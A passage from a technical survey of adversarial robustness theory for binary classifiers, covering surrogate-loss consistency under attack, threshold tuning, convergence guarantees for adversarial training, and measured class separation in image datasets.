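The proof that the condition is sufficient generalises this. A near-optimal score must nearly minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the data after the optimal attack has moved the examples. Under the condition, there is some c > 0 such that any score between −c and c has an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, whatever the probability of label +1. A near-optimal score can therefore fall in this range only where very few of the moved examples land. Elsewhere, the score is at least c away from zero, so small errors cannot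 change its sign.

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the excess adversarial zero-one risk is at most the excess adversarial ρ-margin risk. This holds because the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the zero-one loss and the two minimum adversarial risks are equal. So if a classifier's adversarial ρ-margin risk is within 0.01 of the minimum, its adversarial zero-one risk is also within 0.01 of the minimum.

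However, these losses are harder to minimise. The ρ-margin loss is flat for negative scores, so an example whose worst-case score is negative contributes nothing to the gradient. The zero-one loss has the same problem, which was the reason for replacing it. The shifted sigmoid loss has a slope everywhere, but it is nearly flat far from τ.

Consistency in this sense also compares a score with all measurable functions, but training chooses only among the functions a given network can compute. For a modified ρ-margin loss, Frank, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove a bound that applies to restricted classes of functions.

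### Keeping the convex loss and moving the threshold

Li and Telgarsky accept the counterexample but reject the conclusion. They prove that a near-minimal convex risk does guarantee a near-minimal error rate if one may choose the threshold after training. For the logistic loss and any score g, their theorem gives

(lowest adversarial zero-one risk of g over all thresholds) − (lowest possible) ≤ 1.22 × √(excess adversarial logistic risk of g).

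The constant is √6/2. In the theorem's general form, the power and constant depend on how fast the lowest expected loss falls below ℓ(0) as the probability of label +1 moves away from 1/2.

The proof uses the decomposition of the surrogate risk into one labelling problem for each threshold. Write Z for the lowest zero-one risk that g achieves at any threshold, and Z* for the lowest that any classifier achieves. At a threshold u > 0, one kind of mistake costs exp(u) times as much as the other. Cutting g at u causes mistakes with probability at least Z, and each costs at least the smaller amount. The optimal score's weighted risk at u is at most Z* times the larger amount. If Z exceeds Z*, then g is worse than the optimum by a definite margin at every threshold between 0 and ln(Z/Z*), and by symmetry at the corresponding negative thresholds. Integrating this margin gives

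excess logistic risk ≥ 2(Z + Z*) × [ ln 2 − H(Z/(Z + Z*)) ],

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). Li and Telgarsky simplify the right-hand side using Z* ≤ 1/2 and Z ≤ 1, which produces the factor 1.22.

This explains why one bad threshold adds so little to the surrogate risk. In the two-group example, a wiggle of height δ causes bad classification only at thresholds between −δ and δ, and the integral over that short range is small. A score that classified badly at all thresholds near 0 would have a large surrogate risk.

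The guarantee is weak. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 guarantees only that some threshold comes within 0.12 of the lowest error rate. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, the excess risk must be below 0.00007. The unsimplified inequality gives a tighter bound when the optimal error rate is low. For an excess risk of 0.01, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.067 when Z* = 0.19, as in the two-group example, and at most 0.007 when Z* = 0, where the bound is linear.

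Moving the threshold away from 0 can also slightly raise the adversarial zero-one risk, because the labelling at threshold t is optimal when the two kinds of error are weighted slightly unequally. Two inequalities from the same proof imply that, for an exactly optimal logistic score, a threshold of t multiplies this risk by at most exp(|t|), which is an increase of at most about 1% at t = 0.01.

The two positions are compatible because they make different assumptions about the threshold. Meunier and colleagues are right that no convex loss is safe for every distribution if the classifier always thresholds its score at 0. But convex losses are enough, as Li and Telgarsky argue, when we can still adjust the threshold.

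### What choosing a threshold takes

The best threshold depends on the data distribution, so we have to estimate it from labelled examples that we did not use for training. Searching over thresholds takes little compute, because one attack per example is enough to compute the error rate at every threshold. Each attack finds the lowest score on a +1 example's perturbation set, or the highest on a −1 example's, and that score determines the thresholds at which the example counts as an error.

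The number of examples needed is also manageable: with 10,000 validation examples, the estimated adversarial error rate is within 0.03 of the true rate at all thresholds simultaneously, with 95% confidence. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on estimating distributions.

An exact attack must find the lowest score on a perturbation set, and Li and Telgarsky note that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for this. In practice people use methods such as projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Such an attack may stop at a point that is not the worst, and then the measured error rate is too low.

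A wiggle makes this problem worse. Suppose the lowest score in some perturbation set is −0.01 and the attack stops at 0.01. The attack falls short by only 0.01 in logistic loss, but at threshold 0 it misses a classification error. With a weak attack, we could measure an error rate of 0.19 for the falling score in the table when the true rate is 0.28, and we would see no reason to move the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the same shortfall makes no difference because both scores are below the threshold.

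### Distributions for which a convex loss is safe

The examples so far are artificial, and a convex loss that fails for some distributions may still be safe for a given one. In 2024, Frank showed that when the inputs have a density, a loss is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, meaning that all optimal labellings differ only where changing the labels does not affect the adversarial error. The result covers any loss that is consistent without an attacker and for which a score of 0 minimizes the expected loss when both labels are equally likely. Every convex loss with a negative slope at 0 meets these conditions, including the logistic loss.

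One direction of the proof assumes that uniqueness fails. The largest and smallest optimal +1 sets then differ on a region where the optimal score can be 0, and some set between them is not optimal. Frank sets the score to 1/n on the part of the region inside that set and to −1/n on the rest of the region. As n grows, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but the labelling stays the same and is never optimal.

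Conversely, uniqueness means that some optimal attack puts no examples at balanced points, where both labels are equally likely. A near-optimal score then has the right sign at almost all points where moved examples land, and is far enough from zero there that the attacker gains little by moving them elsewhere.

When uniqueness fails, a small change to this argument shows that the extra error is, in the limit, at most half the probability that the optimal attack puts at balanced points. Both earlier examples reach this bound. The attack puts 18% of the probability at such points in the two-group example, where the extra error is 0.09, and all of it there in the two-input example, where the extra error is 1/2.

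Some cases show where the line falls:

- If both classes are Gaussian with mean 0 and different variances, uniqueness holds at every radius, so the logistic loss is consistent.
- For Gaussian classes with means m and −m and equal variances, the logistic loss is consistent only for r below m.
- If the classes are more than 2r apart, the lowest adversarial error rate is zero and the loss is consistent, whether or not the inputs have a density.
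- In Frank's example without a gap, where the probability of label +1 switches from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0, the loss is not consistent at any positive radius. For r up to 1/3, a wiggle on the zero level can add 0.75r to the error rate. Against a weak attacker, the failure is real but small.

Frank expects uniqueness when the attacker is weak, the distribution is sufficiently regular, and the best ordinary classifier is unique, but finding a general condition is an open problem. For inputs with more than one dimension, there is also no general method for checking whether uniqueness holds for a given distribution.

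### Consistent but slow

Consistency describes only the limit, so a score can classify very badly under a consistent loss even when its excess risk is very small. For the two Gaussian classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, the logistic loss is consistent at r = 0.9 because r is less than 1. The optimal score is 0.2u, which has an adversarial logistic risk of 0.688 and an adversarial error rate of 46%.

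The continuous score 0.01 × sin(10u) completes a full oscillation every 0.63, so every perturbation set, an interval of length 1.8, contains a point with score 0.01 and one with score −0.01. The attacker can therefore cause an error on every example. Yet the adversarial logistic risk is 0.698, only 0.010 above the minimum. Lowering the threshold to −0.02 labels everything +1 and brings the error rate back to 50%.

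We therefore need a bound on the excess error in terms of the excess surrogate risk. In 2025, Frank proved three such bounds for the fixed threshold 0, under different assumptions.

The simplest bound applies when the lowest adversarial error rate is zero. Whenever the classifier makes an error, some point in the perturbation set scores on the wrong side of 0, where the loss is at least ℓ(0). The error rate is therefore at most the surrogate risk divided by ℓ(0). For the logistic loss, 1/ℓ(0) = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, so an excess risk of 0.01 guarantees an error rate of at most about 1.4%.

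The second bound allows label noise but assumes that no moved example lands near a coin flip. Suppose that q, the probability of label +1 after an optimal attack, differs from 1/2 by at least α wherever moved examples land. (For the original data, this is known as Massart's noise condition.) Then

excess zero-one risk ≤ 2.618 / (ℓ(0) − C(½ − α)) × excess surrogate risk,

where C(p) is the lowest expected loss when label +1 has probability p, and 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2.

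To prove this, Frank considers an example that is classified correctly where the optimal attack moves it, but would be misclassified at another point the attacker could choose. If the score at the first point is well above zero (for a +1 example), the loss must differ noticeably between the two points, so the optimal attack is noticeably weaker than the worst one against this score. If the score there is close to zero, it is far from the best score for q. Either gap increases the surrogate risk. Balancing the two cases gives the constant 2.618.

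In the two-group example with r ≤ h, the optimal attack does not move the data, so α = 0.4. For the logistic loss the factor is 7.1, so an excess risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.071. This bound holds even at r = h, where every optimal score is discontinuous. Frank gives a similar example with label probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, for which the factor is 20. Once r exceeds h, some moved examples land at balanced points and the assumption fails, even though the original data are no noisier than before. Frank leaves open which conditions on the original data guarantee that the label probabilities of the moved data stay away from 1/2.

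If a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution, the same bound holds with α = 0 and no assumption about the data. For the ρ-margin loss, this bound has a factor of 5.2, while the direct proof gives a factor of 1, so the general constant is not the best possible.

The third bound requires only uniqueness up to degeneracy. It combines the square-root rate from problems without an attacker with a function that measures how many moved examples have q close to 1/2, and it weakens as that number grows. For Gaussian classes with means m and −m, the bound weakens as r approaches m, as the example of the oscillating score suggests it must.

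This last bound confirms that the error rate converges, but it is too loose to give useful numerical estimates. An error rate can never exceed 1, and for Gaussians with means 0.7 and −0.7, variance 1 and r = 0.35, the bound falls below 1 only when the excess logistic risk is below about one ten-millionth. Frank describes one of its constants as an artefact of the proof and leaves the best possible rate open. Li and Telgarsky's bound does not assume uniqueness and already guarantees a bound of 0.12 at an excess risk of 0.01, provided one can find the right threshold.

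## What adversarial training is proved to reach

Every bound on the error rate so far applies to a score whose adversarial logistic risk is already close to the minimum. In practice, such a score has to be found by training a network on a finite sample. The usual method is adversarial training, which is gradient descent on attacked versions of the training inputs. Li and Telgarsky prove that an idealised form of it gets arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial logistic risk of any measurable score, even if every optimal score is discontinuous. The discontinuity affects how large the network and the sample have to be.

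### The algorithm

Each step of adversarial training has two parts:

1. For each training example, find the point in its perturbation set where the current network has the highest loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss at these points with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

The second part treats the attacked inputs as fixed, although the worst points would move if the weights changed. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, explains when we may ignore this. Let φ(W, u) be the loss at u of a network with weights W, and let F(W) be the largest value of φ(W, u) over a perturbation set P. Suppose that P is compact and that φ and its gradient with respect to W are continuous. If we move the weights in a direction v, then F changes at the rate

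max over the worst points u of ⟨v, ∇φ(W, u)⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and the worst points are those where φ(W, u) reaches its maximum. If there is only one worst point, the gradient of F is simply the gradient of the loss at that point, which is what the algorithm uses.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues justified adversarial training with this theorem. They acknowledged that its conditions do not hold for their networks, because ReLU units have kinks and their attack finds only approximate worst points. Adversarial training still consistently reduced the adversarial loss in their experiments.

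### Ties and weak attacks

When several points tie for the worst, the gradient at one of them may be misleading. Suppose the score is f(u) = a + bu, with weights a and b starting at 0. The only example is at 0 with label +1, and the attacker can move it by up to 2. The score starts at 0 everywhere, so all points from −2 to 2 tie.

If the attack returns −2, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 changes the weights to a = 0.05 and b = −0.1. The score at −2 rises to 0.25, but the score at 2 falls to −0.15, so the worst-case loss rises from 0.693 to 0.771. The worst-case loss also rises with a smaller learning rate, because the score at 2 falls by 1.5 times the learning rate.

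*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample of this kind to a corollary that Madry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. Its alternative method, Danskin's Descent Direction, runs several attacks on each input. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it then searches for the weighted average of the resulting gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example above, averaging the gradients at −2 and 2 cancels the change in b, so the step gives a = 0.05 and b = 0 and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.668.

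Near-ties seem to be common in practice. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that attacks on the same input from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses. We should also expect ties close to the optimum. In the two-group example with r = h, the optimal score is constant on almost every perturbation set, so all the points in such a set tie.

It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method improved robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network). For ReLU networks with batch normalisation, ordinary adversarial training still did better, which they say current theory cannot explain.

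A weak attack causes a different problem because it may not find a truly worst point. For losses that are not smooth in the weights, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) restates a general version of Danskin's theorem, which requires at least one such point. If the attack returns any other point, the computed gradient can be zero and training can stop.

For example, take the score max(0, wu) with w = 1 and an example at 0 with label −1 that the attacker can move by up to 1. The worst point is 1, where the loss is 1.313. An attack that starts at a negative u stays there because the score is flat. The loss there is 0.693 and its gradient with respect to w is zero, so the weight never changes.

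### Why training can converge anyway

Proofs of convergence avoid the problem of ties by not requiring the loss to fall at every step. They analyse the near-initialization regime, in which the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network is almost linear in them. For a fixed input u, the logistic loss is then almost convex in the weights, and so is the largest loss over a perturbation set. In the convex case, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, the gradient g at any one worst point is a subgradient of F, which means that for all weights Z,

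F(Z) ≥ F(W) + ⟨g, Z − W⟩.

So a small enough step against g brings the weights closer to every Z with a lower worst-case loss, even if it raises the loss. In the example with the flat score, the step raised the loss from 0.693 to 0.771. But it moved the weights closer to a much better choice, a = 1, b = 0, and cut their distance from it from 1 to 0.955.

For a step with learning rate η from W_i to W_{i+1}, the subgradient inequality gives

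‖W_{i+1} − Z‖² ≤ ‖W_i − Z‖² − 2η(F(W_i) − F(Z)) + η²‖g‖².

Let F now be the adversarial risk on the whole training set. In Li and Telgarsky's network, ‖g‖² is at most ρ²F(W_i), where ρ is the fixed scale of the output. This holds because the gradient of the score with respect to the weights has length at most ρ, and the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 or the loss itself. Adding up T steps and rearranging gives

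average of F(W_i) ≤ [2/(2 − ηρ²)] × F(Z) + ‖W_0 − Z‖² / ((2η − η²ρ²)T).

The best weights found during training do at least as well as the average, so the algorithm keeps the weights with the lowest adversarial training risk instead of the last ones.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that adversarial training may never converge if the attacker and the classifier take turns giving their exact best response to each other instead of taking small steps. This can happen even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium in which the classifier is robust.

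### Li and Telgarsky's theorem

Li and Telgarsky train the weight vectors w_j of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network described at the start, with m hidden units and the logistic loss. The initial weights W_0 are random Gaussians. They assume a perfect attack and train for T steps, or until the weights are more than 2R_Z from W_0. Z is any set of reference weights, and R_Z is at least as large as each of 1, ηρ and the distance from W_0 to Z.

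Their Theorem 4.1 applies if ηρ² < 2 and the network is not extremely narrow. With high probability, the adversarial risk of the trained network on new data is at most

[2/(2 − ηρ²)] × (adversarial risk of the reference network)

plus three error terms, up to constants and logarithms:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Optimisation: too few steps | R_Z² / (ηT) |
| Generalisation: too few examples | ρR_Z (D + √(rm)) / √n |
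| Linearisation: the network is not exactly linear in its weights | ρR_Z^(4/3) D^(1/3) / m^(1/6) |

As before, D is the number of input dimensions, n is the number of examples, and r is the farthest the attacker can move any input. All three terms also have a factor 1/(2 − ηρ²), which is close to 1/2 for the settings below. "Reference network" here means its linear version, in which the hidden units keep the on/off pattern set by the starting weights.

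The optimisation term comes from the inequality for the average risk. If training stops early because the weights have moved more than 2R_Z, they are at least as far from Z as they were at the start. Summing the single-step inequality then gives the same bound without the optimisation term.

The generalisation term bounds the gap between the adversarial risk on the sample and the true risk, for all weights within the stopping radius. Without an attacker, the part with √(rm) disappears. To bound that part, Li and Telgarsky split the attacked score into the score at the original input and the change caused by the perturbation. Moving an input by r switches roughly a fraction r of the hidden units on or off, which changes the gradient of the score by about ρ√r. The attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the proof has to control this change for all nearby weights at once,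 which introduces the factor √m. A cruder argument would give a term that grows linearly in m and does not shrink with more data.

What remains is the approximation error, which depends on how good a reference network we can find. Li and Telgarsky start from a continuous score whose risk is close to the measurable optimum, which exists by their result on continuous scores. They approximate it with an infinitely wide network,

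f(x) = average over Gaussian v of ⟨U(v), x⟩ × 1[v · x ≥ 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They then draw a finite reference network from this average. (To allow constant terms, they add an extra coordinate to each input that the attacker cannot change.) Let R be the largest length of U(v), or a small minimum value set by ρ and η if that is larger. The reference weights are then within R/ρ of the starting point.

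Corollary 4.2 combines these results. For every ε > 0 there is a finite R such that, if ρ is of order ε, η is of order 1/ε, and T, m and n are large enough, training comes within a constant times ε of the lowest adversarial logistic risk that any measurable score can achieve. With a well-chosen threshold, a near-optimal error rate then follows from Li and Telgarsky's earlier theorem.

### Where the jump is paid for

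The corollary's guarantee holds whether or not the optimal score is discontinuous, but the size of R depends on whether it is. Li and Telgarsky prove that R is finite for every ε, but they do not bound how fast it grows as ε shrinks.

We can bound its growth from below, because an infinitely wide network of complexity R has slope at most R. When the input moves from x to x′, about half of the hidden units are on, and they change the score by at most R/2 per unit of distance. Other units switch on or off, and together they add at most another R/2.

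A score with a steep ramp therefore needs a large R. In the two-group example with r = h, every score with slope L has an excess risk of at least 0.241/L. A score within ε of the optimal risk must have a slope of at least 0.241/ε, so R must grow at least as fast as 1/ε. With h = 0.5, and the inputs scaled to fit within distance 1 of the origin as the theorem requires, R must be at least 0.51/ε.

Without an attacker, a smooth score is optimal in the same example, so a single finite R works for every ε. The same is true for any r below h, but the R needed grows at least as fast as 1/(h − r) as r approaches h.

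The next table shows how this changes the sizes that suffice for Corollary 4.2, ignoring constants and logarithms and keeping the dimension fixed. In the last column, we assume that R grows exactly like 1/ε, the slowest growth possible for the jump at r = h.

| Sufficient size | Order | Factor when ε halves, R fixed | Factor when ε halves, R like 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | (R/ε)² | 4 | 16 |
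| Hidden units | (R/ε)⁸ | 256 | 65,536 |
| Examples, no attacker | (R/ε)² | 4 | 16 |
| Examples, fixed radius r | r(R/ε)¹⁰ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The tenth power arises because the generalisation term requires n to be at least rmR²/ε², and the linearisation term requires m to be of order (R/ε)⁸. It applies once rm exceeds 1. With R/ε = 10, that happens at a radius of r = 10⁻⁸, so in practice the tenth power applies to any attack.

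For the two-group example with h = r = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, R is at least 51, and the formula's upper bound on the number of training examples needed exceeds 10³⁶. Two hidden units can compute a near-optimal ramp for this example, and fitting it would not take that much data. The bound is this large because the proof covers all distributions and keeps the network almost linear in its weights.

By Corollary 4.3, if ρ = n^(−1/6), η = n^(1/6), T = n and m = √n, the risk of the trained network converges to the measurable optimum with probability 1 as the number of examples n goes to infinity. With these settings and R fixed, the slowest error term is the linearisation term, which shrinks like n^(−1/36), so halving it takes about 69 billion times as many examples.

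Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) find in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that adversarial training can reduce accuracy under attack when there is little data, though it helps when there is enough. Their finding applies to a class of perturbations that people can see, and it does not contradict a theorem about large samples.

### Testing the assumptions

Li and Telgarsky's guarantee holds against the strongest, or perfect, attack, but only if training uses that attack too. One of their open problems is whether training with projected gradient descent (PGD) could give a guarantee against perfect attacks, or at least against PGD itself on new data.

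The stopping rule requires knowing R_Z, and hence R, which depends on the unknown distribution. Li and Telgarsky suggest instead choosing, in practice, the weights with the lowest adversarial risk on a validation set, but they leave the proof to future work.

The bound is only useful if rm is much smaller than n, so the network's width has to grow more slowly than the sample. Corollary 4.3, for example, pairs a million examples with 1,000 hidden units. The evidence is mixed on whether this limit is real. Li and Telgarsky cite studies of linear regression in which too many parameters hurt accuracy under attack. But in Madry and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better, and small ones could end up predicting a single class. Width helped more at small radii, which fits the factor rm in the bound.

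**The weights stay near their starting values.** With R/ε = 10 and (R/ε)⁸ = 10⁸ hidden units, the stopping radius is about 20. If the movement is spread evenly over all hidden units, each weight vector can move about 0.002, while its initial length is about √D. The network therefore hardly changes which features of the input it detects and learns almost entirely by recombining random ones. Li and Telgarsky expect real training to leave this regime early, probably well before robust overfitting, when error under attack rises on new data but keeps falling on the training set.

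The proof also covers only binary classification with the logistic loss and networks with a single hidden layer. Li and Telgarsky list classification with more than two classes and state-of-the-art networks as open cases.

### Guarantees for the training set

Two earlier results cover weaker attacks, but they bound only the loss on the training set. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, allow ReLU networks with any number of layers H and any attack, even one that does nothing. After each step, they move the weights back into a small region around the starting point if they have left it. They prove that at some step

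loss under the attack used in training ≤ lowest worst-case loss in the region + ε.

The attack doesn't have to be perfect because the argument compares the network with the reference network at the points the attack found, where the reference network's loss can't exceed its worst-case loss. But the guarantee applies only to the attack used in training. A network trained against PGD will resist PGD on the training examples, but a stronger attack may still succeed. The required width grows like R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where R now measures the size of the region and H is the number of layers, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the required width by 65,536.

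The lowest worst-case loss in the region may itself be high. Gao and colleagues show that two-layer networks can make it small if the perturbation sets of two training inputs overlap only when the inputs have the same label. However, the required width is exponential in the input dimension D. They attribute this to general functions of D variables having an exponentially large norm in the relevant function space. Li and Telgarsky's R may depend on D in a similar way.

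Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove the exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks and do without moving the weights back. They assume that all training inputs have length 1 and are at least δ apart, whatever their labels, with δ > 2r. The network then reaches a training loss of at most ε under the attack used, with a width polynomial in D and in

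(n/ε)^(1/γ), where γ = δ(δ − 2r).

The proof constructs a score that equals approximately y_i on the whole perturbation set of each input x_i:

f(x) = Σ y_i q(⟨x_i, x⟩).

The polynomial q should be close to 1 if x is a perturbed version of x_i, and close to 0 if x is a perturbed version of another input. In the first case ⟨x_i, x⟩ is at least 1 − r²/2, and in the second it is at most 1 − (δ − r)²/2. The gap between these bounds is γ/2, so q must rise from near 0 to near 1 over that gap. A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree.

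The exponent 1/γ grows as the classifier has to be steeper. For δ = 1, it is 1.1 at r = 0.05, 10 at r = 0.45 and 50 at r = 0.49. In the two-group example, the slope of the optimal score likewise grew without limit as the reaches came close to touching. Zhang and colleagues argue that real data are far from this limit, since typical radii are at most 1/20 on their scale and they found that very few pictures in a sample of 500 from CIFAR-10 were close to another one.

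Zhang and colleagues also had to show that the network stays almost linear in its weights at every input simultaneously, because the attacker can choose any input after seeing the network. Earlier proofs controlled one input at a time, and extending them to all inputs would have required exponential width. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a network of width m, near-linearity fails at a single input with probability at most about exp(−m^(1/3)), which is small enough to cover a fine grid of inputs with only polynomial width.

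These separation conditions rule out cases where the optimal score has to jump. If the perturbation sets of differently labelled examples are closed and disjoint, those in a finite training set are always some distance apart, and a continuous score can fit every label. The conditions also rule out dense data with label noise. In the two-group example, neighbouring inputs on the right often have different labels and nearly the same perturbation set, so no score can have a small worst-case loss on all of them. Li and Telgarsky avoid this restriction by comparing the trained network with a reference network instead of with zero loss.

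### Guarantees with a real attack, and recent results

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analyse training with PGD itself and bound the error under perfect attacks on new data. Their result holds for two-layer networks of any width with any bounded starting weights, but it makes the strong assumption that a straight boundary separates the classes with a margin larger than r. The optimal classifier is then linear and does not need a jump.

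They change the loss that the attack maximises from ln(1 + exp(−z)) to −ln(1 + exp(z)), where z is the score times the label. Both losses fall as z rises, so the same point maximises both. But when the network is confidently right, the original loss is nearly flat, which slows the attack, while the new one is steep. In their experiments, the change did not significantly affect the trained networks' performance.

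Reaching an error of order ε takes on the order of 1/((margin − r)²ε²) training steps, each of which needs an attack of order r²/ε steps. With a margin of 0.2, raising r from 0.1 to 0.19 multiplies the number of training steps by 100. For nonlinear networks, the bounded error counts only attacks that push the score past zero by some minimum amount, which can be made arbitrarily small by scaling down the output weights.

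Other results, like the rate that Liu and colleagues prove, assume that training finds the exact minimum. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk on a sample, so the random fluctuations of this risk are approximately normal for large samples. It also proves that the best classifiers and attacks for the sample converge to those for the full distribution. These results do not show that gradient descent on a network solves the optimisation problem.

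*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies how fast gradient descent reaches the robustness that training can produce as a side effect of favouring large margins. In its setting, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to a robust network. Gradient descent with ordinary steps provably approaches the robust margin slowly. Earlier work had shown this slow convergence only for linear models.

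## Whether continuity explains the errors of trained networks

As Richardson and Weiss recount in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020), one of the first explanations of adversarial examples came from Szegedy and colleagues, who suggested in 2014 that the decision boundaries of neural networks are "discontinuous to a significant extent", as if a network had to tell the rational numbers from the other real numbers. The theorems on optimal scores raise the opposite possibility, that trained networks err under attack because they are continuous and the best score is not.

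This can only happen if some images of different classes lie at most 2r apart, so that their perturbation sets touch or overlap. If they are always farther apart, a continuous score with moderate slope can classify all of them correctly under attack. Even when the optimal predictor must be discontinuous, continuous scores can get arbitrarily close to the lowest risk, so continuity can add much to the risk only if something limits the slope.

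### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes). For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they repeated the measurements with randomly assigned labels.

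| Dataset | Usual radius r | 2r | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every smallest distance is above 2r, though only slightly for SVHN. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images to get these figures. One SVHN picture, for example, occurs twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, so no classifier can get both copies right, even without an attacker.

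This kind of separation is a weak property. A distance of 0.2 means that two pictures differ by 0.2 in at least one colour value, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them, so most pictures are far apart whatever they show. With random labels, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label falls only from 0.479 to 0.476. The smallest distance stays above 2r for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, even though nobody could predict random labels for new images. It does fall, however, and Yang and colleagues emphasise this because it shows that real classes are better separated than random ones.

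### A continuous classifier for separated classes

For separated classes, Yang and colleagues write down a continuous score that withstands every attack. Suppose that images of two classes are always at least 2s apart, and let

f(u) = (distance from u to the nearest −1 image − distance from u to the nearest +1 image) / (2s).

For an image labelled +1, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2s, so the score is at least 1. Moving an image by r changes each distance by at most r, so the score changes by at most r/s and its slope is at most 1/s. The score therefore keeps its sign as long as r is less than s. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the class whose nearest image is closest.

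In the CIFAR-10 training set, s is 0.106, so the slope is at most 9.4. At r = 0.031 the attacker cannot push the score of any +1 image below 0.71. Multiplying the score by 5 raises the slope limit to 47 and brings the worst-case logistic loss down to 0.03 or less. (These figures follow from the measured distances. Yang and colleagues do not give them.)

Yang and colleagues also let the training procedure use the test images and their labels, to check that real networks can compute such a function. Networks of standard design reached an accuracy under attack of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These figures do not measure how well the networks predict, because training used the test data, and a stronger attack might lower them. But they are good evidence that continuity does not stop an ordinary network from fitting these particular images robustly. Without the test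 images, the same training method and type of network reached only 42% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test set.

### What a finite sample can show

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the full distributions are separated. Images of different classes might come very close to each other, but too rarely for such a pair to appear in the datasets.

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.2 of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of new images are that close to one. However, the 50,000 training images are a tiny share of all the pictures that could belong to these classes, so a new image may well have a close neighbour of another class among the pictures nobody collected.

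Label noise is also hard to see in a sample, because each picture usually occurs once, with one label, so p(x) appears to be 0 or 1 everywhere. In a sample from the two-group example, all the points would be distinct. At a small enough radius their perturbation sets would not overlap, and a continuous score could fit every label, including the tenth that differ from their group's majority.

### The lowest possible error on a set of images

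At larger radii the perturbation sets do overlap, and some errors become unavoidable. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate how many for two classes with k images each:

1. As in the conflict graph, they link two images of different classes if these are at most 2r apart. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong.
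2. They find the largest possible number M of linked pairs in which no image occurs twice.
3. Each of these pairs costs at least one error, so the error rate under attack is at least M/(2k).

Some classifier provably attains this bound. With 2,000 images per class and 400 pairs, for example, the lowest possible error rate is 10%.

They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. This time they used Euclidean distance, because the classes are so well separated when distance is measured by the largest change to any one pixel that the bounds are uninteresting. They then used PGD to attack adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks' error rates exceeded the lower bound, and the gap grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged beyond a radius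 of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

Pydi and Jog did the same calculation for classes 3 and 5 and report very similar results for other pairs. On CIFAR-10 the lowest possible error is still zero at a Euclidean radius of 3, and also when the attacker may change every colour value by up to 40/255, five times the usual amount. The result at radius 3 means that images of the two classes are always more than 6 apart, so the distance-based score of Yang and colleagues could separate them with a slope of 1/3.

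So the failure of training at a radius of 1.5 is unlikely to come from a forced jump. It can't come from a lack of data either, because the errors are on training images. The remaining explanations are the optimisation and the capacity of the network. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at such radii a large fraction of the attacked images lie close to the decision boundary, which makes the problem very hard.

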